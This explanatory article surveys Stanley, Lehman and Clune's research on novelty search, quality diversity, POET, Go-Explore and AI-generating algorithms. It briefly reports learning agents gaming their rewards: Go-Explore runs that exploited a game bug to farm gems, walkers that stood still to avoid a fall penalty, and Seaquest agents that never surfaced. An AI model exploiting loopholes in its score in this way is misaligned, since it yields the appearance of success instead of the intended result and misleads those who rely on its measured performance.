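# Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune: their joint research and where their aims differ

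## Novelty search, quality diversity and how the three came to work together (2007–2016)

Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune are computer scientists known for their work on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end. Natural evolution is the standard example, and in much of their research they try to reproduce something like it in a computer. Stanley was a professor at the University of Central Florida when the work began. Lehman was his doctoral student there and finished his thesis, *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty*, in 2012. Clune studied philosophy before earning a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010. He taught at the University of Wyoming from 2013 and is now a professor at the University of British Columbia. Until about 2016 he worked mostly apart from the other two, though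 often on algorithms they had invented.

### Evolutionary search and deception

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidate solutions and scores each one. It then copies the better ones with small random changes (mutation), sometimes mixing two parents (crossover), and repeats. In neuroevolution the candidates are neural networks, typically ones that steer a robot by turning sensor readings into motor commands, and evolution alters the networks' connections. Stanley began working on neuroevolution in the late 1990s, when it was, as he later wrote for O'Reilly, "an unusual, even obscure field". He became known in the field for NEAT, a method he developed with Risto Miikkulainen. NEAT begins with very small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to evolve before complicated ones.

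The score normally measures an objective, such as the distance between a robot's final position and the exit of a maze. Ranking robots this way is often misleading, because the ones closest to the exit may not be the ones a few mutations away from reaching it. A robot that drives straight at the exit and gets stuck in a dead end just short of it scores very well, and nearly every small change to it lowers its score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, the woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get out, you have to push your fingers further in, which looks like the wrong direction.

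Researchers call it deception when improving the score leads the search away from the solution. The search must then go through stepping stones, which are discoveries that make later ones reachable, often without resembling them. An objective-based score may well rank these stepping stones near the bottom.

### Picbreeder

Stanley's own doubts about objectives came from Picbreeder, a website he built with his students. A visitor saw 15 similar images made of geometric shapes or swirls, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019). The site bred a new set from the images the visitor liked. Each image was a composition of mathematical functions that the site could mutate. Visitors could also publish an image for anyone else to breed further.

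In 2007 Stanley tried to breed more alien faces from an image of one that another user had bred, but mutation turned it into a car. He told his university, UCF (2015), that the car "is what inspired everything".

Picbreeder keeps the ancestry of every image, so Stanley could check whether the car was a fluke, and it was not. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, report that the close ancestors of most complex images look nothing like them, and that users who set out to breed a particular thing often failed. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then set finished Picbreeder images as targets for evolution. The same algorithm, with the same image encoding, could not effectively breed them again. This is stronger evidence than the car anecdote, because users had already shown that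 those images could be bred.

Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, but at every step a person looked at the pictures and decided which were worth keeping. It therefore doesn't show that search works without any guidance.

### How novelty search works

A computer on its own had no such eye in 2008, so Lehman and Stanley replaced it with something a program could measure: how different a candidate's behaviour is from what came before. They introduced the resulting algorithm, novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It goes like this:

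1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour space, meaning the features by which to compare two candidates' behaviours. For a maze robot these can simply be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Each new candidate runs, and the algorithm notes the point where its behaviour falls in that space.
3. The algorithm computes the candidate's novelty, which is its mean distance to the k nearest points. These come from the current population and from an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel in their day.
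4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the point enters the archive for good.
5. The most novel candidates reproduce. The algorithm checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only in order to know when to stop.

As a formula, with μ₁ to μₖ standing for the k nearest neighbours of candidate x:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Suppose k = 2, the archive holds the end points (1,1), (2,1) and (6,5), and the goal is at (2,3). One robot stops at (2,2). Its nearest neighbours are (2,1), at distance 1, and (1,1), at distance 1.41, so its novelty is the average of the two, about 1.2. A second robot stops at (6,1), which is 4 away from both (2,1) and (6,5), so its novelty is 4. An objective-based search selects the first robot because it ended 1 unit from the goal, while the second ended about 4.5 units away. Novelty search selects the second to breed from. This helps if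 a wall stands between (2,2) and the goal and the way round it passes through (6,1), because the second robot is then a stepping stone to the goal.

The reward for reaching an area also shrinks after a robot has been there. Once (6,1) is in the archive, a robot that stops nearby at (6,2) has a novelty of 2 instead of about 3.6, so the search keeps moving to new areas.

### The maze and walking experiments

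Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated wheeled robot with six range sensors and four more that showed roughly where the goal was. NEAT evolved the robot's neural network with the same settings in every condition, and the conditions differed only in whether robots were scored by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. They used a medium maze with dead ends near the goal and a hard maze in which a search could succeed only by first evolving robots that ended much further from the goal. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

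A second test used a three-dimensional two-legged robot that sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 simulated seconds to walk. The objective-based search rewarded distance travelled. Novelty search compared the position of the robot's centre of mass, second by second, with those of earlier walkers.

| Test | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
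| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tried | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Walking, best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting by a random number, so the objective gave the search no useful guidance. In the walking task, more than 40% of the objective-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. Results for novelty search varied a lot from run to run, though, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, and some of its walkers were poor.

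Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply "better". For a fairer test in their 2011 chapter, they generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes of different lengths, and ran each method ten times on every maze. This time they evolved small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes, but its success also fell as the routes got longer. No method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps.

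### *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

Stanley and Lehman took the argument to general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that reaching an ambitious goal depends on many earlier discoveries, most of which don't resemble it. Vacuum tubes, an example Stanley discusses in OSV's *The Trap of the Objective*, had to come before computers, but nobody could have found them by looking for devices that resembled a computer. Measuring progress towards a distant goal is therefore misleading, and more so the more distant the goal is. They recommend instead following what is new or interesting and collecting stepping stones without knowing what they will lead to.

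The argument doesn't apply to modest goals. SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* gives the example of losing weight, where Stanley sees no need to explore. Stanley also made a social version of the argument at a workshop on innovation, saying that it is in your interest for other people not to follow the path you think is right, because they will lay the stepping stones for your discoveries.

The experiments support the first part of this quite well. Following a score can be worse than having none, even on an ordinary problem. The step from mazes to science and careers is an analogy, and hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. The ancestors of the car looked nothing like a car, but the same is true of the ancestors of all the images that led nowhere. The random mazes also show that novelty search struggles to reach specific distant goals, so someone who gives up the objective may end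 up with something good but has little assurance that it will be what they wanted. Lehman and Stanley accept this. They summarize novelty search as "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them", and they mean the part about abandoning goals as seriously as the part about achieving them.

### Is it just random search?

Novelty search solved the hard maze 39 times, against 4 for random selection. This is evidence against many researchers' suspicion that it was just random or exhaustive search, trying everything in no particular order until something worked. Lehman and Stanley argue that it differs because novelty gets harder to find. At first, crashing into a different wall is new. Once robots have crashed into the nearby walls, a robot has to avoid walls to do anything new, and later it has to get through doors. They argue that the search accumulates skills in this way.

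A related worry is that novelty search may fail to find solutions when the behaviour space is large. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, which gives a space of 400 dimensions, and novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. Removing two outer walls, however, cut its success to 5 runs in 100. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, state that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. The two maze results suggest that the number of dimensions matters less than how many useless new behaviours the environment allows. A robot enclosed by walls must learn to steer to reach new places, but one that can leave the maze can keep reaching them just by veering off at slightly different angles. Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to restrict which behaviours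 count as novel.

Somebody has to choose that restriction and the behaviour space itself. This seems a more serious objection than the charge of randomness. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 runs of 40, because robots in quite different places counted as the same. Choosing the features requires some of the knowledge that used to go into the objective.

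They also responded to the criticism that novelty is itself an objective. They use "objective" to mean a description of a region of the search space that the search should reach. Novelty doesn't specify such a region, and what counts as novel changes with every discovery. The distinction is fair, but novelty search still maximizes a number, like any other evolutionary algorithm.

### Clune's separate route

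Clune first became involved with Stanley's work by testing HyperNEAT, a successor to NEAT, from outside Stanley's group. HyperNEAT uses an indirect encoding, in which the genome holds a small function that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, instead of listing every connection. One piece of genetic information can therefore shape many parts of the network, and patterns such as symmetry take little genetic information to encode. From 2008 to 2010, Clune and colleagues at Michigan State published several papers on HyperNEAT. They used it to evolve gaits for four-legged robots, tested whether it produces modular networks, and examined how sensitive it is to how an experimenter lays out a problem in space. Clune's first paper with Stanley, co-written with Robert Pennock and Charles Ofria, came out in 2011 and was about how indirect encodings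 perform as problems become more or less regular.

He treated novelty search the same way. Lehman and Stanley had said that it accumulates skills, but nobody had tested this. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune evolved 50 robots that could solve the hard maze, then moved them to a larger one where a memorized route would run into a wall. Before any further evolution, these robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks did. Random networks with the same number of neurons also did worse, so network size alone did not explain the difference.

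Velez and Clune then placed a goal at each of 14 positions in the new maze and let evolution continue from each set of robots. The robots from novelty search reached the goal in fewer trials than the random networks at all 14 positions, and the difference was significant at 10 of them.

Finally, Velez and Clune compared the novelty-search robots with robots that objective-based search had evolved in the original maze. The two groups did not differ significantly on the 14 goals and barely differed in exploration. Velez and Clune took this as support for Lehman and Stanley, because objective-based search clearly isn't random and novelty search produced robots just as skilled. The result also means that novelty search gave its robots no special talent for exploring. Its advantage was that it produced successful robots more reliably. All 50 novelty runs yielded a solver, while Velez and Clune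 needed 306 objective-based runs to collect 50. These results come from one pair of mazes, and they wanted to repeat the experiment in others.

In *Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2016) found a different weakness in ordinary novelty search: it produced specialists in a maze that called for several skills. Rewarding each robot for doing new things within its own lifetime produced individuals that explored the whole maze, and combining the two rewards produced robots with more skills than either reward did alone.

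### Quality diversity

Novelty search does not directly reward performance. Once a robot has walked in a certain way, a better version of the same walk earns little reward. Performance can be rewarded too, but a single contest for performance brings back the old problem of losing diversity. Mouret and Clune, retelling a point of Lehman and Stanley's, compare it to having butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. The fast kinds would win and the rest would disappear, however good they were for their kind.

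Lehman and Stanley responded in 2011 with Novelty Search with Local Competition. It scores each candidate on novelty, as before, and on how well it performs against its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour space, so candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. This was an early example of quality diversity, a family of algorithms that search for many different kinds of solution and the best of each kind.

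Jean-Baptiste Mouret, a researcher in Paris, and Clune made the idea popular with a simpler algorithm, which they called MAP-Elites. It divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. It first fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its candidate to produce a child, and finds the cell where the child belongs. It keeps the child if that cell is empty or if the child is better than the candidate already there.

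In an invented example, a grid has four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and light or heavy robots, and speed is the measure of quality. After the random start, the short, light cell holds a robot of speed 5 and the tall, heavy cell holds one of speed 2. The other two cells are empty.

| Step | Parent | Child | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tall, heavy, speed 2 | Tall, light, speed 1 | The cell is empty, so the child moves in |
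| 2 | Tall, light, speed 1 | Short, light, speed 6 | The child beats the occupant (speed 5) and replaces it |
| 3 | Short, light, speed 6 | Tall, heavy, speed 1 | The occupant (speed 2) is faster, so the child goes |
| 4 | Short, light, speed 6 | Short, heavy, speed 4 | The cell is empty, so the child moves in |

Step 2 is an example of goal switching, in which a solution developed for one niche takes over another where it does better. The fastest robot on the map descends from the slowest, and a search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded that ancestor at step 1. So diversity helps even someone who wants only one good robot, because each cell can supply stepping stones for the others.

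There is some evidence that real runs go this way. Mouret and Clune evolved networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina and sorted them by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, Lehman and Stanley's Novelty Search with Local Competition, and random sampling on all four of their measures, including the quality of the single best network. Most parents were fairly near their children on the map, but over many generations the lineages passed through distant regions before reaching their final cells. Mouret and Clune traced only four complete lineages, and they published the paper as a preliminary draft, warning that they would redo the experiments. The comparison with Novelty Search with Local Competition is also inconclusive, because random sampling filled more cells than that algorithm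 did, which seems odd and which they could not explain.

Innovation Engines, a 2015 project by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune, was a more direct test. They evolved images with MAP-Elites and replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with a neural network trained on photographs, which scored how well each image fitted each of many categories of object. Mouret and Clune report that, in the key comparison, MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than separate searches devoted to one cell each. Goal switching would explain this, because a separate search cannot build on solutions found for other cells.

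Quality diversity soon proved useful outside simulation. Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites to build a large repertoire of walking gaits for a robot, which could draw on them to adapt quickly when damaged. The work made the cover of *Nature* in 2015.

### The first joint papers and Geometric Intelligence

By this time Clune was building on Lehman and Stanley's ideas as much as testing them, and in 2016 he and Lehman began to publish together. With Sebastian Risi they applied Innovation Engines to three-dimensional objects. With Henok Mengistu they wrote *Evolvability Search*, about selecting directly for evolvability, roughly a candidate's capacity to have usefully varied offspring. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) showed that novelty search also favours evolvable candidates, though it doesn't select for evolvability directly. This happens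 even when the behaviour space has limits, because novelty search keeps rewarding candidates that move about the space easily.

Stanley co-founded Geometric Intelligence, an AI start-up, according to O'Reilly, and Clune joined as a senior leader in 2015. Uber bought the company and turned it into Uber AI Labs, and from 2017 Stanley, Lehman and Clune published papers together in quick succession.

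They still had to solve a problem with novelty search and quality diversity, which *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) described as "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching". There are only so many places to go in a maze, for example, and only so many sensible ways to walk. Natural evolution keeps going because its solutions create new problems, as when trees made giraffes possible. To keep going, an algorithm would have to invent its own challenges. POET, one of the best-known results of the Uber years, was designed to do this.

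## Uber AI Labs: POET and Go-Explore (2017–2021)

Stanley, Lehman and Clune all worked at Uber AI Labs in San Francisco, where Clune was a founding member and a senior research manager from 2017 to 2019. Stanley and Clune were co-senior authors on both POET and Go-Explore, a position that usually goes to the people who supervised the work, and Lehman was a co-author on both. Their colleague Rui Wang was first author on POET, and two other colleagues, Adrien Ecoffet and Joost Huizinga, were first authors on Go-Explore. In 2019 Stanley, Lehman and Clune gave a joint tutorial on quality diversity, indirect encodings and open-ended algorithms at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

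Clune moved to OpenAI in early 2020, and OpenAI hired most of his old Uber team a few months later, according to Heaven (2021) in *Getting AI to create itself*. Some of the Uber work therefore came out after the people who did it had left Uber.

### Novelty search with larger networks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. By 2017 researchers usually used deep neural networks for this, which are far larger than the networks novelty search had evolved. Several early Uber papers aimed to make evolution work on these larger networks. In 2017 Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues, including Stanley, Lehman and Clune, reported that genetic algorithms can compete with standard methods at training deep networks. Another paper introduced safer mutations for such networks.

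Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) applied novelty search to deep networks in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted evolution strategies, a method that tests many slightly altered copies of a network and shifts the network's weights towards the copies that score best. They replaced the score with novelty, or combined the two, and developed five networks side by side.

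In one test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for walking forwards, with a three-sided enclosure in its way. When trained with ordinary evolution strategies, it walked into the enclosure and got stuck in every run. The most successful version of the algorithm followed the reward until it stopped improving, then gave more and more weight to novelty until the humanoid got out. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents trained with ordinary evolution strategies learned to stay at the bottom shooting fish and never came up for air, for a median score of 960. Agents trained with an equal mix of reward and novelty reached about 2,330.

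When there was no trap, seeking novelty tended to reduce performance. Without the enclosure, the humanoid learned to walk by seeking novelty alone, but not as well as by following the reward. These results support using novelty to supplement a score more than to replace it. They also depended on an informative behaviour space. In the Atari tests, Conti and colleagues compared the console's entire memory at every step of the game, yet none of their versions scored a point on Montezuma's Revenge, the game for which Go-Explore later became known.

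### How POET works

Each of these searches still had one fixed task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that generates its own tasks. It keeps a population of environments, each with its own agent. In the experiments, an environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course with gaps, stumps, stairs or rough ground, and an agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

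1. POET starts with flat ground and a random network.
2. At regular intervals it copies some courses and changes the copies slightly, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. Only courses whose own agent already scores at least 200 have offspring.
3. It tries an agent on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is too hard for now, and a higher one means there is too little left to learn.
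4. The most novel of the remaining courses join the population. Once the population is full, at 20 courses in the main experiment, the oldest course leaves whenever a new one arrives.
5. Every agent keeps training on its own course, by evolution strategies.
6. At regular intervals POET tries each agent on the other courses, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor does better than the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

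The last step is goal switching, as in MAP-Elites. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied the course and added small stumps, and the crouching agent kept stumbling on them. After several hundred more iterations, it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the agent with the upright gait learned on the harder course scored 349, while the crouching agent, trained for as long without transfer, scored 309 and never stood up.

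POET combines earlier work by Stanley and by Clune. Its most direct predecessor is minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Stanley introduced in 2017. They evolved mazes alongside neural networks that had to get through them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them, even though the method used no measure of novelty.

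Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this algorithm. It doesn't push networks to get better at mazes they have already solved, and it discards any maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if a little training would be enough. POET therefore trains each agent and accepts courses that an agent can only partly complete. The transfers come from Innovation Engines and from a later algorithm by Huizinga and Clune for robots with many tasks.

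### POET against direct training and a curriculum

Wang and colleagues first took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one using the same evolution strategies. They did five runs per course, with up to 16,000 steps per run. The best scores were between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The reward was again deceptive. The walkers typically moved forward to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

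A sensible teacher would not start a walker on such a course, so the second comparison was with a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course. The agent moved to the next step whenever it scored 200. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to that target.

Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in a standard "hardcore" version of the task. The curriculum often solved courses that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three. In each of its three runs, POET solved courses that met one, two and all three conditions. In three further runs without transfer, it solved no course that met all three.

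This is good evidence that detours can help. But the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so POET was almost certain to do better in the comparison. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, POET is not guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance. The training budget also left out POET's simultaneous training on other courses, any of which might have supplied the useful detour. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Someone who needs a walker for one particular course would have to consider both that computing time and the chance that POET never generates a similar course.

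### Enhanced POET

The original POET could vary only a few numbers, such as stump height, and each had a maximum. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) made three main changes to try to remove these limits.

The first was the environment encoding, in which a small network now takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network is the same kind of evolving function that produced Picbreeder's images. It starts simple, can grow more complex without limit, and can in principle produce any landscape.

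This made the old novelty measure useless, because it compared courses by their stump heights and gap widths. The new measure compares courses by how the agents rank on them. POET runs all its present and past agents on a course, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks.

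Suppose three agents rank 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. A slightly bumpy course that ranks them in the same order is at distance 0 and counts as nothing new, however different it looks. A course with high stumps might favour the third agent, which wastes energy by walking with one leg raised, and reverse the order to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. Calculating this distance requires no description of the obstacles, so the measure could work in quite different kinds of environment. On the old obstacle courses, it reached the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made measure but took 82% more computation.

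The third change was a way to measure progress, which is hard to do for an algorithm with no goal. Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents so far and that POET later solved. By this count, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still finding new courses at 60,000, although a little more slowly after 30,000 because the harder courses took longer to learn.

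They also made transfer stricter by requiring an incoming agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores. The share of transfer attempts that ended in a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, and POET needed a fifth less computation to reach the same difficulty. Many transfers in the original version had evidently been flukes, although transfer still mattered.

A better test supported the earlier comparison with direct training. It took 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs, added a second training algorithm called PPO, and allowed as much computation as POET had used on each course, including transfer attempts. Direct training and a smooth curriculum could solve early courses, but both did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

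POET's main limit remains its narrow range of possible environments. Every environment is a strip of ground, and the walker's body never changes. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to run out of courses that the walker can physically cross. They blame the domain and consider the algorithm "arguably unbounded", but an experiment with obstacle courses can't show whether they are right. Most of the agents were also specialists that did poorly on other courses, including many older ones.

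### How Go-Explore works

POET trains each agent to score well on its own course, but it has no target for which courses the search should arrive at. Go-Explore does have a target, a high game score, and it collects diverse game states in order to reach it.

Go-Explore's main tests were two Atari games on which most learning algorithms failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms, and so many small penalties that algorithms often learned to stand still. The usual remedy was intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, much as novelty search rewards unfamiliar behaviour.

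In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) proposed two reasons why this was not enough. The first, which they call detachment, can happen when an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, then wanders into the east one and finishes it. By then it has used up the bonuses on the way back into the west maze and may have forgotten the route, so it never explores the other half. The second, derailment, happens when an agent tries to return to a promising place but the random actions it uses for exploring throw it off course.

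Go-Explore deals with both by keeping a record and by separating the return from the exploration:

1. It groups similar game states into cells. In the simplest version it shrinks each picture to 11 by 8 grey pixels, and pictures that then look the same belong to one cell.
2. An archive holds every cell reached so far, with the actions that led there, the score and a saved copy of the game.
3. The algorithm picks a cell, with a preference for those it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new.
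4. It returns to that cell by loading the saved game, without exploring on the way.
5. From there it takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it keeps going in one direction.
6. New cells enter the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

Like MAP-Elites, Go-Explore keeps the best entry in each cell. But its cells represent places in the game instead of styles of behaviour, and it extends a route, whereas MAP-Elites would mutate a whole solution and run it again. This phase uses no neural network.

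The first phase produces a fixed list of button presses, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase, robustification, uses this list to train a neural network that plays reliably. The network starts near the end of the recorded route and trains until it matches the recorded score from there. Its starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until it starts from the beginning of the game. Training includes random disturbances so that the network learns to recover from mishaps. On Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of training attempts succeeded with one recorded route, but all five attempts succeeded with ten routes each.

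### The scores

The team improved the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which *Nature* published in 2021. The scores below are averages for the finished networks. "Domain knowledge" means that the cells recorded the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. Hand-written detectors extracted this information from the screen during exploration, but the finished networks took only the screen as input.

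| Game and type of cell | *Go-Explore* (2019) | *First return, then explore* | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken pictures | 43,763 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 666,474 | 1,731,645 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall, shrunken pictures | – | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | 59,494 | 102,571 | 0 | 6,463 |

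The runs without domain knowledge are the fairer comparison with earlier algorithms, and were still a large advance. The much higher scores, including the one above the human world record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge, depended on people specifying what matters in the game. Better cells raised the score about 40 times on Montezuma's Revenge and about 15 times on Pitfall. Go-Explore did not remove the problem of choosing a behaviour space for novelty search, because choosing the cells is the same problem.

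Diversity also does not stop a search from exploiting its score. In the 2019 Go-Explore experiments without domain knowledge, 57 of 100 exploration runs solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of these, the best route used a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems continue to appear. The team discarded those routes before training the networks.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO received no reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore, again using domain knowledge, found solutions for all four shelves, two of which had latched doors. Its trained networks succeeded in 99% of trials.

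### The argument over resetting the game

The 2018 blog post that first announced Go-Explore started a debate about whether the method had an unfair advantage. It explored a deterministic game, in which the same actions always have the same result, and could return to any saved moment, which a robot in a real building cannot do. Most competing methods had to handle randomness throughout training and start again after every death.

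In the *Nature* paper, Ecoffet and colleagues replied that reinforcement learning needs so many trials, and can be so unsafe in the real world, that its most impressive applications are trained in simulators anyway. Any simulator can save and restore its state, so they see no reason to avoid using that ability. The team still tested the finished networks under the standard Atari rules, which include randomness.

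They also built a version that never reloads a game. It trains a network to return to a chosen cell despite the game's randomness, and then explores from there. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, well above earlier algorithms and average human players. Exploring with the trained network found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

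This answers the charge that Go-Explore was only a trick with saved games. But resetting helped a lot. The version with resets scored about 18 times as much as the version without them on Montezuma's Revenge, and five times as much on Pitfall. The scores were still rising when training ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the version without resets only with domain knowledge, so they did not show that Go-Explore can work with neither.

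### What came after

On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore outscored the novelty-seeking networks of 2017. Its Atari record was not unique, because Agent57, an unrelated algorithm, passed average human scores on the full set of Atari games at about the same time, though under easier test conditions.

Other researchers took up both algorithms. Natasha Jaques and Michael Dennis at Berkeley built PAIRED, which generates mazes to train another AI system, and Heaven describes it as inspired by POET. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) used Go-Explore to look for failures in a simulated autonomous system.

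The most direct successor is *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), by Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune. It keeps the archive and still returns to a saved state before exploring. But it uses a foundation model, a large model trained in advance on very broad data, to decide which state to return to, which actions to try there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. The original used hand-written rules and random actions for these decisions.

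## Clune's AI-generating algorithms and Stanley's case against objectives

In *AI-GAs*, published a few months after the first papers on POET and Go-Explore, Clune (2019) included POET in a plan for producing general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. The plan is to build an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which itself learns how to produce general AI. Much of the reasoning behind the plan comes from Stanley and Lehman.

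### The manual path and the three pillars

Clune thinks most AI researchers implicitly follow a different plan, which he calls the manual path. They search one at a time for the building blocks of intelligence, such as better kinds of memory or better ways to explore. Clune lists nearly 60 candidates and calls the list very partial. Somebody would then have to combine the right versions into one machine, and a block that works well with some blocks may work badly with others. The successful attempts he mentions combined only about six to thirteen blocks. He thinks the full job might need something like the Apollo programme, whereas science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

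An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. A slow, expensive outer search would produce agents that learn quickly, much as evolution produced human brains. Clune divides the work into three "pillars":

- The algorithm searches for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect. This was the most developed pillar in 2019, and such searches had already beaten human designs on standard image benchmarks.
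- The algorithm learns how to learn. For example, the outer search can train a network on many different tasks until it picks up new ones quickly.
- The algorithm generates the environments and data that its agents learn from, in a suitable order. Clune considers this the hardest pillar and the one researchers understand least.

Clune gave two main reasons to expect AI-generating algorithms to succeed. First, learned systems tend to replace handmade ones once there is enough data and computing power. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems by hand, then let machines learn how to combine handmade features, and from about 2012 let them learn the whole system. Second, evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence. He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain, mainly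 because of the computing power the algorithm would need.

Neither reason is as strong as it looks. Learned vision systems won because researchers could score them on how accurately they labelled pictures, and nobody has a comparable way to score a set of environments. Evolution shows that the approach can work given a planet and billions of years, but not that it can work with far fewer resources. Clune acknowledges that this is an open question. His forecast is also hard to test, because he accepts that the manual path might need only a few building blocks but says that this result would look more like an AI-GA and support his approach.

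### Teaching towards a known task

Researchers had already tried letting agents create challenges for each other, for example by playing against copies of themselves. Clune objects that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the game stays the same. He credits Brant and Stanley's coevolving mazes, the forerunner of POET, with first making him think about optimizing environments directly.

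One way to do this is to generate training material for a task chosen in advance, which Clune calls the target-task approach. His example was a project then under way at Uber. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, with Lehman among the authors and Stanley and Clune as co-senior authors, trained one network to teach others:

1. A generator network takes some random numbers and a label, such as the digit 7, and produces an artificial training example.
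2. A new learner network, with random weights and a randomly chosen architecture, trains on a few batches of these examples.
3. The learner takes a test on real data.
4. The algorithm works backwards through the learner's entire training to calculate how small changes to the generator would have affected the test result. It adjusts the generator accordingly and starts again with a new learner.

The algorithm searches for the generator G that minimizes L(θ(G)), where θ(G) is the learner's weights after training on data from G and L is the learner's error on real data. It doesn't reward G for producing realistic data. Suppose a learner must learn a single number, 2. It starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the example it is given. One step on a real example, 2, moves it only to 1, while one step on an artificial example, 4, moves it to 2, so the unrealistic example trains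 it better.

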